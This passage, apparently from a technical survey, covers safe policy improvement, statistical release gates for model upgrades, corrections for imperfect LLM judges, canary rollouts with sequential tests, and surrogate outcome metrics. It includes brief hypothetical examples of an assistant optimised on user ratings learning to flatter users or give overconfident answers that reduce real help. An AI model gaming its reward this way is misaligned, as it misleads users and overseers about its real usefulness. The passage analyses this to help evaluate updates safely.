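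Their repair also requires the new policy's choices to be at least as good on average as the baseline's in every state, judged by the returns that followed each action in the log. The loss is then at most ε · G / (1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G is the largest absolute return. The proof requires those returns to be independent, but returns from overlapping stretches of one long log are not.

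Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired algorithm on the 25-state benchmark, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. They set the guarantee at 21.5 points, against 29.5 for the baseline. In the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, the algorithm averaged 29.6 points with 5,000 recorded steps and 32.1 with a million. A sharper inequality, which accounts for the variance of the returns, raised the million-step average to 35.4. The guarantee allowed for failure in 1% of runs but held in all of them, which suggests that the bound is loose.

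When the parameters were tuned for performance, the best of the SPIBB family was another soft variant, which counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget. Like the looser version of the original SPIBB, it has no proven guarantee.

### Getting more from the same log

The factor 2^S makes the data requirement grow in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed it by treating each transition as a chain of yes-or-no questions: did the first state follow, and if not, did the second? Each question has only two outcomes, so its probability is easier to estimate. The chain exists only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same. A further refinement replaces the general inequality with the beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about a single probability more exactly. With the settings of the ten-state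 example, the formulas give these requirements per pair:

| Bound | 10 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 100 million |
| Yes-or-no chain | 15.1 million | 21 million |
| Chain with beta distribution | about 10 million | about 16 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible in practice. When they lowered the experimental thresholds by the ratio that the new bounds justify, SPIBB needed about half as much logged data to begin improving on the grid's baseline.

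Pooling records reduces the amount of data needed even more. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, consider environments in which several state-action pairs share an unknown probability, such as the chance of slipping on any square of an icy grid. If the company knows which pairs share it, the algorithm can add up their counts. This cut the data requirement by a factor of more than a hundred on the grid and in a biased game of rock-paper-scissors.

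In three of the five test environments, some of the 1,024 runs fell below the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling because one wrong estimate affected many pairs. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues point out that every drop stayed within the permitted loss ζ, but that is little reassurance at a threshold of 200, where ζ was about 2,895 points in one environment.

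*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies a policy that keeps collecting data while it learns, instead of learning from a fixed log. Each update stays close to the current policy, and the guarantee depends on how well a learned model predicts transitions and rewards rather than on simple counts. On 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed logs and studies shielding, which restricts the actions a policy may take. It also notes that the baseline's probabilities can be estimated from the log if the company doesn't know them.

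### The same counts with a different reward

A visit count indicates how precisely we can estimate the next state and the average logged reward from the log, but not whether that reward is the right one.

Suppose the assistant can answer a question either confidently or with caveats. The baseline does each half the time, and the log holds 20 million examples of both. Users rate the confident answer 0.8 and the cautious one 0.6, but experts would score their real help at 0.5 and 0.6. SPIBB learns to always give the confident answer, which raises the average rating from 0.70 to 0.80 but lowers real help from 0.55 to 0.50. If the company replaced the ratings with the experts' scores and kept the same counts, SPIBB would always give the cautious answer instead, although the statistical part of ζ would be identical.

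More data can even exclude the true reward from the proof. The proof covers all environments whose transitions and rewards lie within an error allowance of the estimates, and the allowance shrinks as the counts grow. In the ten-state example, suppose the ratings at some pair overstate real help by a tenth of the maximum reward. After about 2,700 visits to that pair, the allowance is smaller than the bias, so the proof no longer covers the environment with the true reward. This happens long before the 17.4 million visits needed to guarantee ζ = 0.1 in ratings. By the worst-case bound from the opening section, a further loss of 0.2 in real help could go undetected with biases of this size, however many records the company collects.

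Petrik and colleagues assume that the reward is known and describe estimating it as a straightforward extension, but the estimate would converge on the logged reward. Engelen and colleagues also speed up learning by deleting, before any data come in, actions that cannot be optimal under the given reward, whatever the transition probabilities are. If that reward is wrong, they may delete the action that helps users most.

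Copying the baseline gives some protection against reward hacking. If a new flattering phrase appears in three records, all with top ratings, unrestricted optimisation might adopt it everywhere, whereas SPIBB leaves it as rare as before. But if the baseline already flatters users in 30% of its replies, the log will hold plenty of examples, and SPIBB may raise the share to 100%.

Using several rewards is safer than using one. Wienhöft and colleagues mention a multi-objective extension by Satija and colleagues (2021), in which the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline on each recorded reward. If the assistant's log also showed whether users came back the next day with the same problem, such a rule could block a change that raised ratings but reduced lasting help, though it can't protect anything the log doesn't record.

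The company could also keep a second count of the records that experts have scored for real help, and copy the baseline wherever either count is low. In the ten-state example, about 1,300 scores per pair, or 53,000 in total, would be enough to estimate average real help at every pair to within a tenth of the maximum reward, with 90% confidence. The company would then optimise the experts' scores instead of the ratings. Errors in the reward could still cause a loss of 0.2 at first, but they would now be sampling errors, which more scores would reduce.

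## A release test for a single model upgrade

SPIBB relies on situations that recur, but long conversations with an assistant rarely do. A company upgrading a large model usually has a simpler problem, because it has a finished candidate and a set of test examples on which it can run both versions. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a release gate for this case that compares the candidate with the baseline on predefined *slices* of use, such as languages, topics or customer groups. If the candidate fails on any slice, the company keeps the baseline unchanged.

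Scoring each slice separately reveals losses that an average would hide. For example, a candidate might gain 2 points on nine slices but lose 10 on the tenth. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) found, in exploratory tests across several versions of language models, that tests for particular risks caught regressions that overall metrics missed.

The company fixes the slices, the scores and the *non-inferiority margin* (the largest loss on the metric that the gate allows) before it sees any test results. Both versions then answer the same examples, and the test uses the difference between their scores on each one. This pairing removes the variation caused by some examples being harder than others. In an artificial case that Zhang and colleagues built to show the effect, pairing cut the variance of the estimated change by a factor of about 200.

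### Three ways to read the same result

Let D̂ be the measured change on one slice, σ its standard error and ε the margin. For a 5% error rate, z = 1.645. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three release rules, and illustrate them with a harmful candidate whose true loss is 0.20, where ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.10:

| Rule | Release if | Lowest measured change that passes | Chance of releasing the harmful candidate |
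|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | −0.05 | 0.067 |
| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε | −0.21 | 0.558 |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε | +0.11 | 0.00083 |

The no-detected-harm rule blocks a candidate only when the data show that it is worse than the margin allows. A team uses this rule when it ships an update because its tests found "no statistically significant regression". Under this rule, weak evidence favours the candidate. With a quarter of the data, the standard error would double to 0.20 and the rule would release this candidate 81% of the time, rising to about 95% with almost no data.

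Non-inferiority testing requires evidence that the candidate's loss is smaller than the margin before it is released. With a quarter of the data, the test would release the harmful candidate 0.8% of the time. For any candidate whose true loss exceeds the margin, the release rate stays below 5% however little data there is. However, a good candidate also fails when there is too little data.

The 5% limits the chance that a harmful candidate passes the test, not the share of released models that are harmful. Suppose that 90 of a team's next 100 candidates are harmful but lie just beyond the margin, so each passes about 5% of the time, and that the ten good ones each pass 45% of the time. The gate would release about nine models, and half of them would be harmful.

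Real release gates sometimes mix the rules. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trains a small language model on tasks that the model itself proposes, and releases a new version only if it passes a significance test for improvement. But on suites of tasks that earlier releases could already do, the gate only requires that measured accuracy fall by no more than 0.05. This is the best-estimate rule, so a candidate whose true accuracy on one of these suites has fallen by just over 0.05 would pass that check about half the time. The gate also sensibly counts any check that nobody ran as a failure.

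### Many slices, many candidates

A company deciding whether to release one candidate doesn't need to correct for multiple testing if it runs 32 tests at the 5% level and requires the candidate to pass all of them. If the candidate is too harmful in German, it passes the German test at most 5% of the time, and the other 31 tests can only lower its chance of release. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and the argument holds even if the results on different slices are correlated.

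Zhang and colleagues checked this in simulations with 512 examples per slice and 20,000 trials per setting. One slice had a true loss of 0.022 against a margin of 0.02, and all the others improved by 0.08. The rules released this harmful candidate at the following rates:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
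| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule got worse with more slices because it divided the 5% among them to avoid false alarms. This correction required stronger evidence of harm in each slice, which made release easier.

More slices make it harder for a good candidate to pass, because it must pass on every slice. When every slice had truly improved by 0.01 and had 512 examples, the candidate passed the non-inferiority test in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. An unnecessary correction for the number of slices would have cut that 24% to zero. With 2,048 examples per slice, the candidate passed the uncorrected test in nearly every trial, even with 32 slices. Correlation between slices also raised the pass rate. With 512 examples per slice, it rose from 24% to 96% when all 32 slices shared the same random variation.

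The company does need a correction if it wants a separate verdict for each slice, such as "safe in French but worse in German", with a 5% chance of any error among them. Balachandran (2026) makes this correction in *Pay Only for Disagreement* by dividing the error rate by the number of slices.

Trying many candidates is different, because a harmful release then needs only one lucky pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each with a true loss of 0.0205 against a margin of 0.02, and tested them all on 2,048 examples. Releasing any candidate that passed at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, although each candidate alone would have passed only about 3.6% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates brought the figure down to 3.0%. (The simulated candidates had independent results. A hundred near-copies of one model would tend to pass or fail together,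 so the inflation would be smaller.)

The company can avoid dividing the error rate in two ways. It can fix an order in advance, test the candidates one by one at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. Or it can search as widely as it likes on separate development data and submit a single frozen candidate to the gate, much as Thomas and colleagues did with their split log. If that candidate fails, a repaired version needs fresh test data or a sequential test planned in advance. Quality can still fall over a series of successful releases, because each one may lose as much as the margin allows.

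### What a certificate costs in examples

The sample size depends mainly on the *safety surplus* γ, which is the true change plus the margin. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline has a surplus of 0.05 if the margin is 0.05. To pass all K slices with probability 1 − β at error rate α, it is enough to have

n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

examples per slice. W is the width of the range in which a paired difference can fall. Scores between 0 and 1 give differences between −1 and 1, so W = 2. With γ = 0.05, α = 0.05 and 90% power (β = 0.10), the first factor is 800. For one slice,

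n ≥ 800 · (1.731 + 1.517)² ≈ 8,400.

For ten slices, the second square root rises to 2.146 and n to about 12,000 per slice, or 120,000 in total. The number of slices and the number of candidates affect n only through a logarithm. Testing 100 candidates on the same data, with the error rate divided among them, would require about 19,000 examples per slice. The surplus affects n far more. If the candidate truly loses 0.03 on each of the ten slices, it is still within the margin, but its surplus is only 0.02 and n rises to about 75,000 per slice.

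Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in their only experiments with real models. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and set the margin at 0.03. To produce an update, they trained the network further on only the digits 0 to 4, which cut its overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then searched for a good blend of the old and new weights. The best blends were about as accurate as the baseline, but the gate rejected the proposed blend in all five runs and returned the baseline.

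With only 35 to 37 test images per digit, the gate could hardly have approved any candidate. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.41, so a candidate needed a measured gain of about 0.38 on every digit. The baseline already recognised most digits more than 90% of the time, so even perfect answers could not have produced such a gain. In a follow-up, further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy to 95.9%, but the gate still rejected every proposed blend. These experiments confirm that the fallback works but, as Zhang and colleagues say, they don't show that the gate can approve a useful upgrade on a realistic budget.

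The required sample is large partly because the inequality behind the formula allows for paired differences as spread out as their range permits. If two versions differ in correctness on only 10% of examples, with wins and losses balanced, the usual normal approximation gives about 340 examples for one slice instead of 8,400. That approximation doesn't strictly guarantee the error rate, but valid tests that account for the variance could achieve much of the same reduction.

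Balachandran goes further by reducing the number of labels needed. When two classifiers give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so that example needs no label. The change in accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of examples on which they disagree. If this share, measured on unlabelled traffic, is below the margin, the update passes without human labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. In tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of the harmless updates passed with no labels. When labels were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything.

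The method suits quantised models (copies stored at lower numerical precision to save computing power) and routine retraining, where the old and new versions usually give the same output. It is of little use for an assistant that writes free text, because two versions will almost never produce the same reply. Balachandran explicitly excludes open-ended text scored by a judge from the theory.

### What the gate cannot see

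A pass certifies only the average score on each listed slice, so some users within a slice may still be worse off. Like any guarantee based on past records, it doesn't cover later shifts in use. The fallback also works only if the company still has the baseline. Chishti and Oyinloye study hosted models that providers update without announcing a new version, and a company that rents such a model may have no baseline to return to.

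Slices that nobody listed are harder to handle, but testers can still estimate how much they have missed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) draw test sessions at random from the expected use and sort the failures into types. After each session, their method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. The bound holds at every point in the test with 95% probability, so developers can check it as often as they like and stop testing once it is low enough.

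The method was tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with 538 types of failure. Only about a fifth of the sessions had failed, yet it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound on the rate of new failures below 10%. The bound doesn't measure severity, so a misnamed variable counts the same as a deleted database. And because the method tests one system on its own, it can't show whether an upgrade introduced a failure or the baseline already had it.

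Like the earlier guarantees, the gate doesn't account for errors in the score itself. Companies often use another language model to judge free text, so the margin and the certificate are both defined in terms of that model's verdicts.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose the judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The share of answers that the judge accepts is then

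p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. This judge reports 60% accuracy when the true accuracy is 50%, and 84% when it is 90%, so any true change appears only 0.6 times as large in its scores. A release gate that allows the judge's score to fall by 5 percentage points would therefore tolerate a true loss of about 8.3 points, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both versions.

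The correction solves the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The company estimates q₀ and q₁ by having people label a calibration set that the judge has also scored. Errors in these estimates carry over into the result, and dividing by 0.6 makes them larger. If the example judge accepts 70% of answers, Lee and colleagues' confidence interval formula implies that an interval 0.1 wide requires roughly 540 human labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

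In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the correction to certify that a model's failure rate is below a given limit. They calculate the rate at which the judge would flag answers from a model failing at exactly that limit, then subtract an allowance for uncertainty in both the verdicts and the calibration.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers but also 20% of good ones. A model exactly at the limit would have 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 27% of its answers flagged. With 10,000 verdicts and 500 human labels, 50 of them for bad answers, the allowance is 3 percentage points. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than 24% of its answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 5.8%. About 94% of the variance behind the allowance comes from the 500 human labels, so more verdicts would barely reduce it.

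In this example the company would do better without the judge. Using the same 500 human labels directly, it could certify any model with a measured failure rate below about 7.8%. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge adds statistical power. For a model that truly fails 6% of the time, with everything else unchanged, the judge could wrongly flag at most about 3% of good answers and still meet that condition. The limit is low because false alarms easily outnumber failures when failures are rare.

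Feng and colleagues call their control of the error rate a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the sample sizes grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. The certificate also covers only one model at a time, so it doesn't directly show that an upgrade is no worse than the baseline.

### When the judge treats the two versions differently

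Calibrating the judge once and applying the same correction to both versions assumes that the judge is equally good at assessing both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on biology questions with known answers, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Scores from the judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction increased this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A company considering a switch from Gemma to Qwen would have mistaken a loss of accuracy for a very large gain.

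This happened because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each model, along with the difference between them. A small difference does not establish that sharing a correction is safe, though. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the same judge was not clearly better at judging one model than the other, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

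Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem when comparing prompts. An automatic scorer for detecting unsupported claims about things that don't exist achieved an overall F1 of 0.916 (F1 is an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1). But its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though the samples were small and the differences were not statistically significant. In a larger matched comparison, the scorer measured a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference labels gave a difference of 2.3 points. Another language model produced those labels, so the 2.3-point figure may also be wrong.

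Randomised human audits avoid the assumption of equal treatment. The company has the judge score everything, has people score a random subset too, and corrects the judge's result by the average difference between the human and judge scores in that subset. Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 8 points over all examples. On the audited subset, they show a gain of 7 points, while the human scores show a gain of 1. The corrected gain is 8 + (1 − 7) = 2 points. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because people have scored a random sample of both versions' answers.

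*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds a test on this principle. In simulations, its error guarantee held even when the judges were biased, when they shared most of their errors, and when they all failed together on about 8% of the cases. A poor judge only made the test less efficient. However, the selection of answers for human review must be random, or at least independent of the outcome. Balachandran warns that sending an answer for review because a user complained about it invalidates the guarantee.

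The audits limit how much human work a judge can save. In the coding-agent study, Li and colleagues used a judge and random audits to cut the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896, but had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, added 5,000 judge verdicts to 200 human-labelled examples. This narrowed the confidence interval only from 0.094 to 0.080, because the judge accepted too many bad results.

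For a gate that checks each slice separately, the audit also has to cover every slice. A judge can be right on average for a model while overrating its answers in one language and underrating them in another. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own check, which uses fresh human labels to test whether the judge's errors average to zero for each policy. The paper also assumes that the human labels reflect what the people affected by the system value. A random audit can't test that assumption because it only measures how far the judge's ratings differ from the raters'. If the judge and the raters both accept a confident wrong answer, the audit will find no discrepancy and the gate will count the answer as a success.

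## Gradual rollout with automatic rollback

Some failures appear only when real users try the candidate, so companies often release an update in stages. A random 1% of the assistant's users might get the candidate at first, then 5%, then 25%, and finally everyone. Engineers call the first stage a *canary test*. Monitoring software compares these users' metrics with those of a second random group that still has the baseline, and an automatic trigger restores the baseline if the candidate looks bad enough. The two groups must run at the same time because a comparison with last week's figures would also reflect everything else that has changed since then.

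### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

The trigger has to check often, since every hour of delay exposes more users to a harmful change. But an ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the company runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. As data come in, the measured difference fluctuates randomly, and each check is another chance for it to cross the test's threshold. Ten evenly spaced checks with a 5% test raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. If the checks never end, a false alarm is practically certain.

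Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix kept repeating tests designed for a single use. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each designed for a 5% false alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons.

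### A test that may stop at any time

A test is *anytime valid* if its false-alarm rate stays at or below α no matter when the user stops the test. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses such tests to decide whether an update has made a language model more accurate, less accurate or neither, and traces the idea to Jean Ville's 1939 work.

A simple version works like a series of bets. The company pairs each conversation on the candidate with one on the baseline. The harm hₜ in pair t is the baseline's rating minus the candidate's, so it lies between −1 and 1. Starting from M₀ = 1, the company computes

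Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λhₜ)

and rolls back as soon as Mₜ reaches 1/α. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current stake that the company bets on harm. It can change from pair to pair, but the company has to fix it before seeing the next result.

If the candidate is no worse than the baseline on average, each factor has an expected value of at most 1. The company is then like a gambler who starts with $1 in a game that doesn't favour her and stops if she ever reaches $20. She ends with at most $1 on average, so her chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however often the company checks the results.

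Suppose users rate each conversation 0 or 1, and λ = 0.5:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

The product passes 20 at the twelfth pair, and the company restores the baseline.

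Few candidates are this bad. If the candidate does worse in 10% of pairs and better in 6%, the average harm is only 0.04. The product then takes about 600 pairs to reach 20 with λ = 0.25, and about 930 with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.5 the product tends to shrink slowly, because a pair in the candidate's favour halves it while a pair against the candidate increases it by only half. It would still reach 20 by chance in about 86% of rollouts, after about 3,000 pairs on average, but in the rest the alarm would never go off. So a poor choice of λ can't cause extra false alarms, but it can make the test slow to detect a small, steady harm, or miss it entirely.

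### Canary tests at Netflix

Lindon and colleagues use a different construction with the same kind of guarantee. They draw an uncertainty band around the whole distribution of a metric for each version, wide enough to hold at every sample size at once, and raise an alarm when the bands separate. They use the whole distribution because an average can hide the harm that matters. For example, Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a title, and extra delay is worst for users whose connections are already slow.

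Being able to check the results at any time makes the test less precise. With 1,000 observations of each version and a 5% error rate, their formulas give a band of ±0.089 around each cumulative distribution, compared with ±0.047 for a test whose results are checked only once. Narrowing the band to ±0.047 takes nearly four times as much data.

Netflix has plenty of data, and in one of its canary tests the method detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, at a 1% error rate. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another test, a bug stopped titles from playing on several devices, and the method detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the older tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. In the simulation with identical versions, the method raised no false alarms. But two successful cases aren't enough to estimate how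 many regressions the method misses, and it is slower when events are rare, such as starts on an unusual device.

### Proven harm and proven safety

This kind of trigger fires only when the evidence of harm reaches the threshold. Until then, the candidate stays live, and a rollout on a fixed schedule keeps expanding. Weak evidence therefore favours the candidate, as it does under the no-detected-harm rule for releases. In the example with an average harm of 0.04, a stage of 200 pairs would usually end without an alarm.

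A more cautious company expands the rollout only after proving that the candidate is safe. It sets a non-inferiority margin ε, as in the release test for a single upgrade, and computes a second running product with factors 1 + λ(ε − hₜ). The candidate stays at its current share of users until this product reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the average harm is ε or more. If the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, doing better in 8% of pairs and worse in another 8%, the product takes about 400 pairs to reach 20 with ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.3.

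The company can track both products at once, rolling back if the first reaches 20, expanding the rollout if the second does, and otherwise waiting. The Netflix method can also end in either a failure or a pass. Developers set a tolerance, and the update passes once the bands show that the two distributions differ by less than that. Without a way to pass, a canary test of a harmless update would usually run forever. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a 5% error rate, the formulas guarantee a verdict within about 13,000 observations per version.

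### Spotify's rule for several metrics

A candidate can improve one metric while damaging another. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify combines metrics into one recommendation. (An A/B test gives two random groups of users different versions of a product.) Spotify's rule recommends a release only if the change meets four requirements:

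| Type of metric | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one has significantly improved |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every loss is provably smaller than its margin |
| Deterioration | Share of users with a crash | None has significantly worsened |
| Quality | Whether the groups have the planned sizes | No check signals a fault in the experiment |

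A change passes a guardrail test only if it is shown to be safe, but it passes a deterioration test unless it is shown to be harmful. Schultzberg and colleagues concede that passing a deterioration test is no evidence of safety. They keep these tests because they don't require choosing a margin, which suits experimenters without statistical training. They also run deterioration tests on the success and guardrail metrics, since an overly generous margin could otherwise let a clear loss through.

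The rule divides its 5% error rate among the success metrics, because a lucky result on any one of them is enough to count as a success. It makes no such correction for guardrails because a change must pass all of them, just as a model must pass on all 32 slices. But each extra guardrail, like each extra slice, makes a good change less likely to pass. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all ten pass less than 11% of the time. To bring the overall chance back to 80%, Spotify plans each test for a higher pass rate, about 98% with ten guardrails. By the usual sample-size formula, that takes about 2.3 times as many users.

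Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the full rule with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks, running 100,000 trials in each setting. When all the metrics were independent, the rule released a good change 86% of the time with the corrections and 26% of the time without them. When nothing had really changed, the rule recommended a release in at most 4.5% of trials with the corrections and up to 11.3% without them.

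Schultzberg and colleagues observe that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail when it would require too many users. No correction removes the temptation to leave such metrics out. The omitted metrics are then the noisy ones, which for the assistant could easily include lasting help.

### Rolling back a model

Canary releases are routine for ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that few researchers have formally studied them for models whose inputs are drifting. A company may retrain a model because its users have changed. It then compares the new model with the old one while users' behaviour is still shifting, and the same drift may have corrupted the new model.

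*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) considers language-model services that look up documents before answering. An error threshold calibrated for one model doesn't guarantee the next model's error rate, so the paper tests a single hypothesis across the whole deployment, that each successive version keeps its error rate within its certified allowance. The permitted false-alarm rate has to cover mistakes in both calibration and monitoring.

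Rollback is simple in some systems. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a production system that changes a model's inputs gradually and pauses or reverses the change when prediction quality or business metrics cross preset limits. Operators can restore the original inputs immediately without retraining the model.

An assistant that keeps memories or acts in other systems is harder to restore. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that engineers test beforehand. They may need to restore the old tool versions, the routing settings and a snapshot of the memory as well as the old model. If the candidate has written to outside systems, someone may have to cancel those transactions one by one. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed, and the paper advises identifying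 these before the candidate goes live and controlling them more strictly.

In the same paper's simulations, the evaluator overrated the updates. With a bias of 0.25, a naive acceptance rule led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, whether it had 5,000 or 80,000 observations. With a bias of 0.10, it never led to harm. Neither more observations nor an anytime-valid test removes such a bias.

### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

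A trigger that acts within minutes can use only metrics that arrive within minutes, but the company may care more about whether the assistant's users are still subscribed and well served six months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 15 online platforms, whose experiments typically last between three days and three months. It suggests that changes to a chatbot's model or standing instructions may pose a similar problem.

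Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome a *surrogate*. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction. The company first takes older records that contain both the early measurements S and the later outcome Y, along with characteristics X that users had beforehand. From these it estimates the surrogate index,

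μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average later outcome for users with those early measurements and characteristics. It then computes the index for every user in the new experiment and compares the averages of the two groups.

In the linear case, the prediction multiplies each early effect by a coefficient from the older records and adds the results. Suppose that one extra rating point goes with a 10 percentage point rise in six-month retention, and one extra active day in the first week goes with a 2 percentage point rise. A candidate that adds 0.05 rating points and 0.1 active days then has a predicted effect on retention of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 percentage points.

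The method relies on three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The link between early measurements and later outcomes must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. Finally, the treatment must affect the later outcome only through the measured surrogates, so that knowing which version a user had doesn't improve a prediction based on that user's early measurements and characteristics. The company can't test this last assumption, called *surrogacy*, with the two data sets, because the experiment lacks the later outcome and the older records don't show who received which treatment.

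Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme with nine years of outcome data. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. The estimate based on six quarters of early results was close to the true long-term effect, and for average employment its standard error was 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data.

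The index's predictions were less accurate in other trials. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared the index with the real outcomes of nine long-running trials in development economics. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because some surrogates were missing. They suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That would be cautious for judging a benefit, but if the method pulls every effect towards zero, it also makes a harmful update look less harmful and so less likely to trigger a rollback.

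### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve the surrogate, and a better surrogate can go with a better outcome, and yet the treatment can make the outcome worse. This is the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose that the assistant's candidate flatters users and gives less reliable advice:

| Version | Satisfied in week one | Stay, if satisfied | Stay, if not | Stay overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
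| Candidate | 70% | 70% | 50% | 64% |

Under either version, satisfied users are more likely to stay, and the candidate satisfies more users. An index based on the baseline's records predicts that 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74% of the candidate's users will stay. Only 64% do, so retention falls by 6 points instead of rising by the 4 the company expected. The surrogacy assumption fails because bad advice drives users away in a way that week-one satisfaction doesn't capture.

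*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate anywhere in its distribution, and among people with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. The candidate in the table fails only the third. A company can check the second condition during a rollout, but checking the third requires the later outcomes that the surrogate was meant to replace.

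Users with more free time both use a service more and stay with it longer, so older records exaggerate how much extra use causes people to stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how such hidden common causes can produce the surrogate paradox even when the early measurements carry the treatment's entire effect. Some users may also be harmed even when the average result is good. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues (2021) on the proportion of individuals for whom a favourable surrogate may mask harm.

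Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted considered such reversals rare. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. The known exceptions often involve the quality of what users see:

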